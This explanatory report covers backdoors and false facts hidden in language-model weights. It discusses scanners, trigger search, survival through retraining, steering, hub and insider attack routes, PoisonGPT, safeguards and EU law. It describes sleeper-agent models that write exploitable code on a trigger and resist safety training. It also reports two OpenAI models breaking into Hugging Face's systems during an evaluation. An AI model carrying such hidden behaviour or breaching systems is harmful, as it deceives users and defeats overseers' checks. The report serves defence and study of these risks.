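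A detector with many false alarms can still be a useful first filter. In this example, it cuts the number of checkpoints that need a closer look from 100,000 to fewer than 10,000, and only about one in 10,000 of those it clears is altered. The detector is also more informative when there is already reason to suspect tampering. If a company thinks there is an even chance that an intruder altered its model, a flag raises that probability to about 90%.

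Ideally, the closer look would compare the model's weights with the originals. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons usually involve large changes to a few weight vectors. That pattern fits Lazarus better than ROME, which makes a rank-one change spread across a whole matrix, so a defender should check for both kinds of change. Her article quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

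### Searching for the trigger

A defender who finds the trigger can test the hidden behaviour directly, which gives stronger evidence of tampering than unusual weights do. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers. It extracts some of the training examples that implanted the backdoor, which backdoored models tend to memorise. It also uses the distinctive patterns that these models show in their attention heads and output probabilities when the trigger is present.

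The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response (about 88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News. The 13 clean models are weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. Backdoors inserted by editing may be harder for the scanner to find, because an edit can use few or no training examples, which leaves the model less to memorise.

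Other tests have been less encouraging. Qin, Hua and colleagues (August 2025) searched for steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal state that would make it produce the hidden behaviour, and tried to work out the trigger from them. Their best method reliably recovered triggers in simple artificial settings, but no method succeeded in realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models. None reliably exposed the backdoor itself, so a defender may have good reason to distrust a model without learning what it would do.

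### Does further training remove hidden behaviour?

Further training might seem likely to overwrite a hidden edit, but the way training changes weights gives a reason to doubt it. At each token position $t$, the gradient for $W_{proj}$ is the product of a column $\delta_t$ and the key $k_t$ as a row. Let $q$ be the key that the trigger produces. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the layer's output for that key is

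$$W_{\text{new}}\,q = Wq - \eta\sum_t \delta_t\,(k_t^\top q)$$

If the training text never produces keys similar to $q$, every product $k_t^\top q$ is close to zero, and the layer's response to the trigger hardly changes. Training that never includes the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor almost intact. It can still weaken the backdoor by changing earlier layers, which can change the key that the trigger produces.

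Further training is more likely to undo a false fact about a well-known subject. Any training text that places the Space Needle in Seattle produces a key close to the edited one and pushes the output back towards the truth.

Anthropic's experiments with trained backdoors are consistent with this account. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code normally but exploitable code when a cue appeared in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to find. These backdoors came from extensive training, so the results don't show how long a rank-one edit would survive.

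Defences designed to remove backdoors may also only suppress them. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that the original backdoors remained dormant in models treated with existing defences and could become active again. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

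### Can steering switch it off?

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the weights. If a backdoored model represents its bad behaviour along some direction, pushing the state in the opposite direction might prevent that behaviour even if no one has found the edit.

Research from 2024 gave some reason to hope that a tampered model could be recognised. Anthropic built probes that predicted when its sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt, were about to do so. The researchers made the probes from generic pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", without using the trigger or any example of the hidden behaviour. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones, where 50% is chance.

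In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues made a steering direction from the six questions in that work and used it to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. The direction worked no better than random ones. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

The two results are compatible because a probe needs only a direction along which normal and bad behaviour differ, while steering needs one that helps cause the behaviour. Similarly, the layers where causal tracing shows a fact most clearly aren't necessarily the best ones to edit. Harabor and colleagues did better with a direction built from the trigger itself, but someone who has downloaded an unknown model wouldn't have the trigger.

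Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, report more success from choosing the steering direction differently. They use pairs of prompts whose internal representations contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions, even when the backdoor affects both. The differences help separate the harmless part from the rest. They found the defence effective against several leading attacks, so the failed tests rule out only some simple forms of steering.

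Counting how often the hidden response appears is not enough to compare such results, because steering can also remove that response by reducing the model's output to nonsense. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this damage. A steered model may still pick the right option from a list even when its written answers have become much worse.

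## How serious is the risk in practice, and what would reduce it?

The danger from hidden edits depends on who would make them and how the altered model would reach its victims. In a 2025 position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Youssef and colleagues argued that the risk is serious and largely overlooked. They claimed that editing methods suit attackers, that researchers have already demonstrated misuse, that model-sharing sites don't verify uploads, and that few people know about the problem.

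Editing suits an attacker because it takes little computing power and the tools are easy to obtain. Free software libraries apply many editing methods to many models, and their worked examples help people with little programming skill. Youssef and colleagues also cite ROME's scores on zsRE with GPT-2 XL, 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for generalisation. The tests with full written answers showed that such scores overstate how well an edit works in use.

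AI agents may have lowered the skill needed since then. According to *Lazare, veni foras*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found the central idea behind the Lazarus backdoor by itself in February 2026. The Microsoft researchers then spent months formalising the attack, testing it and developing defences, so a reliable version still took expert work.

Youssef and colleagues review several kinds of misuse, including the backdoors, biased answers and false claims described earlier. They also cite an experiment in which edited models spread falsehoods to unedited ones in a simulated community of AI agents. The experimenters had also trained the edited models to be more persuasive, so editing doesn't account for the whole effect.

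Low awareness matters because a user who notices a wrong answer will probably assume the model is weak rather than suspect tampering. Youssef and colleagues added that companies and governments focused on risks inherent in a model and neglected later changes to it. That criticism is now dated. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a white paper on the risks of open-weight models for companies, introduced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). Microsoft published two more warnings about altered models the following month. Security teams now have guidance, but ordinary users may be no better informed.

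### Three objections

Youssef and colleagues answer three objections to their position.

| Objection | Reply from Youssef and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker. | Researchers have fixed the worst failures, and most of the damage comes from locate-and-edit methods. |
| Most people use proprietary models such as ChatGPT, not open-weight ones. | Journalists and privacy-conscious organisations run open-weight models, and an employee could edit a proprietary one. |
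| Unedited models already produce bias and misinformation, so editing adds no new risk. | An edit can be more targeted, and so escape checks that look for general patterns. |

The damage is a bigger problem for a maintainer, who may need thousands of edits, than for an attacker, who may need only one. Newer methods also withstand long sequences of edits better, as BetaEdit did over 10,000 edits. But other families of methods have side effects too. MEND, a hypernetwork, also changed many answers about neighbouring subjects. Even a few edits can do local damage, as *EditRisk-Bench* found with ROME.

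The objection about popularity has weakened as people have connected models to tools. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used programs for running AI agents, let users choose an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Many users also knowingly choose altered models, such as the popular "abliterated" versions. Proprietary models may still have far more users, but one agent with access to a company's systems can do more harm than many chatbots.

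Youssef and colleagues rate vulnerability as low for people who build models and people who fine-tune them, medium for those who use them directly, and high for those who only see the output, such as a journalist's readers. They rate the likelihood of an attack as high for all four groups. Both sets of ratings are judgements and are not based on a count of real attacks.

The third objection is largely right that attackers can cause the same harm without editing. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned training data and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code, and Anthropic also created its sleeper agents through ordinary training. Editing mainly reduces the resources an attacker needs and leaves no poisoned training data for an investigator to find.

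Hidden behaviour in the weights also calls for different defences from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A defender can try to filter out those instructions, but the text that triggers a backdoor can be entirely harmless, so a filter would find nothing malicious to remove.

However, general checks can catch some targeted edits. For example, an ordinary bias test could have caught the edits that inserted a single biased sentence into Llama 3.

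### From an upload to a user's agent

Youssef and colleagues give the example of someone who downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it to summarise news, adds a hidden edit and uploads the result. The model may be better at summarising, so users who test the advertised skill will find that it works. A hub that checks only for malicious code won't detect the edit.

Other people may then fine-tune the model again, merge it with another or compress it to run on a smaller computer. Agents often run these derived versions instead of the original release. Each version can have a different name and publisher, which makes the source of the hidden edit harder to trace. However, further changes to the weights could also weaken the edit.

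Finally, a user connects one of these versions to an agent and gives it access to files and passwords. The agent works normally until the trigger appears in a request or in the output of a tool. The model then writes the attacker's command, and the surrounding software runs it with the agent's permissions. The harm depends much more on those permissions than on the size of the edit, because a short command can fetch a longer program.

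Agent programs expect commands in different formats, and the attack is harder because the attacker can't choose which program the victim uses. In the Lazarus experiments, an edit fitted to some formats produced exactly the intended action 40% of the time in a format it hadn't been fitted to.

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security tried the early part of this route with a false fact instead of a command. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. The page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it didn't disclose the false answer, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face disabled the repository after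 the company publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

PoisonGPT showed that an edited model could be uploaded to a model hub, but gave little evidence about how well such an edit evades detection in testing. Huynh and Hardouin reported that the original and edited models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, but there was no reason to expect an edit about the moon landing to affect that score. Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial interest, since their company was developing a tool to prove where models come from.

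Hugging Face now has more security checks. Its *Hub documentation* lists scans for malware, leaked passwords and keys, and unsafe files in the pickle format, which can run code when opened. It also covers signed uploads and scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, by Carreira and Quintero, announced continuous malware checks on more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories.

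These scanners look for dangerous code. JFrog's, for example, checks whether any code in a model file is malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. A ROME edit changes the values of existing weights, so it adds no code for a scanner to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats behaviour hidden in weights as a separate problem from malware, and a harder one.

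### A person with write access

An insider at a model developer who can change the stored weights between the last safety test and release could put a hidden edit into the official version, without needing a hub or a misleading name. An outsider could get the same access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Pogorelec's report on Microsoft's guidance.

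The two routes call for different defences. A careful user can avoid models from unknown uploaders, but an insider's edit comes from a source the user has good reason to trust. If the model is proprietary, customers can't inspect the weights, so only the developer or an auditor with access can find the change. Unlike most users, the developer can keep earlier copies of the weights for comparison.

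Someone could also alter a genuine model on a hub. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. An attacker with access to a hub's stored files could replace a model without changing its name or publisher.

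### Has anyone found a malicious edit in real use?

There appears to be no public report of a malicious weight edit harming real users. PoisonGPT, the best-known case, was a demonstration. Pogorelec and Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, both reported that as of November 2026 Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, the technique it demonstrated. That statement does not cover every other way of editing a model.

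The lack of known cases of malicious edits is only somewhat reassuring, because model hubs don't routinely look for them and a victim could easily mistake the result for an ordinary error. Nobody has good data on how common these edits are, so it would also be wrong to assume that many have gone unnoticed.

Attackers do use model hubs for simpler crimes. In 2026, a Hugging Face repository impersonated an OpenAI release called Privacy Filter, copying its description almost word for word. The fake repository contained a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers, according to an advisory by the security company HiddenLayer quoted on longform.social. It reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thought the numbers were almost certainly inflated.

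That attack needed no change to a model's weights. As long as ordinary malware works, many criminals have little reason to try anything more difficult. Better malware scanning could make hiding behaviour in the weights more attractive by comparison.

### What each safeguard proves

Alongside the Lazarus study, Microsoft's researchers advise hubs and companies that supply models to audit weights with advanced AI agents, compare each model with its declared base, and test agent platforms against backdoored models. They also advise hubs to show a model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it, with a warning that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety. They advise companies and users to prefer official releases, ask vendors for evidence of what they changed, and restrict and monitor what agents do.

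Each measure addresses only part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | The file comes from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since | Whether the model was clean when its publisher signed it |
| Comparison with a declared base | Which weights differ, and by how much | What the changes do, or whether the base was clean |
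| Weight audit | Whether the weights look unusual | That a model which passes is safe |
| Verified training claim | The stated data and code produced these weights | Whether the data and code were harmless |
| Declaration of edits | What the publisher admits to changing | What the publisher left out |
| Limited agent permissions | Which actions the agent can't take | Whether anyone tampered with the model |

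A digital signature is based on a short fingerprint of the model file, which changes if even one weight does. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone broke into a hub and replaced a signed model, the check would fail. But the publisher of a look-alike repository can validly sign its own altered model, so users have to know whose key to expect. A signature also doesn't protect against an insider who changes the weights before the publisher signs them.

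Comparing a model with its base gives the clearest answer when the two should be identical. If the publisher gives the compression settings, a defender can check a compressed version by compressing the original the same way and comparing the results. Fine-tuned models are harder to check because nobody knows in advance exactly which changes fine-tuning should produce. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update.

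Audits are useful when no trustworthy base model is available, but if tampering is rare, most of the models they flag will be clean. A hub could therefore use audit results to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to remove models automatically.

Verifying a training claim would deal with the news-summary example, in which the publisher did fine-tune the model but also added an edit. Huynh and Hardouin point out two problems with checking such a claim by repeating the training: randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce exactly the same weights, and retraining a large model would often cost too much. They propose making a cryptographic record during training that would tie the weights to particular data and code. Even a perfect record would not show that the data was safe, and poisoned data can also create a backdoor.

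Youssef and colleagues suggest that hubs award a badge to publishers who disclose which editing methods they used and which facts they changed. The scheme would be voluntary, so an attacker could decline to take part, or could declare the harmless edits and omit the malicious one. Declarations are more useful if someone checks them against the weights, because an undeclared change then needs an explanation. Without that check, a badge could make a dishonest publisher look trustworthy.

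They also propose models that only someone with a private key could edit without ruining the model's general abilities. They don't describe a working way to build one, and they acknowledge that it may be difficult. Anyone with an open-weight model can change its weights directly, so the protection would have to come from edits made without the key damaging those abilities.

Limiting an agent's permissions protects against harmful actions even if every other check fails. Microsoft recommends keeping passwords, sensitive files and production systems away from agents that don't need them. It also recommends running generated code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person to approve commands with serious consequences. These measures also help against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes, so they are worthwhile even if malicious edits turn out to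 be rare. However, they don't stop a model from making a false medical claim in a chat, and a person who approves hundreds of commands a day may overlook a bad one.

Because little is known about how often attacks happen, permissions and signatures are the most sensible measures to start with. Both are well established in security, and neither requires guessing how an attacker edited the model. Weight audits are worth adding where an altered model could do serious damage.

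### What EU law requires

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning).

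Youssef and colleagues read the article as covering targeted, malicious changes to language models. The article doesn't mention model editing, but their reading is reasonable when a company builds a high-risk system on a tampered checkpoint. It fits less well when the attacker is an insider, because an employee with permission to change the weights isn't obviously an unauthorised third party.

The article applies only to high-risk systems. A system can qualify because it has a use listed in Annex III of the act, such as assessing whether a person is creditworthy, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, under Annex I. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model approves any loan application containing a hidden trigger. That system would probably qualify under Annex III if the applicants were individuals. A general chatbot or coding agent isn't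 high-risk merely because it runs on an open-weight model. The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, not on the hub that hosted the checkpoint.

Article 15(5) does not apply yet. Most of the act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that the EU adopted in May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

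The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for meeting the Article 15(5) requirements on tampered weights.

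The act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This makes them more relevant than Article 15(5) to the threat of an insider at a leading AI company.
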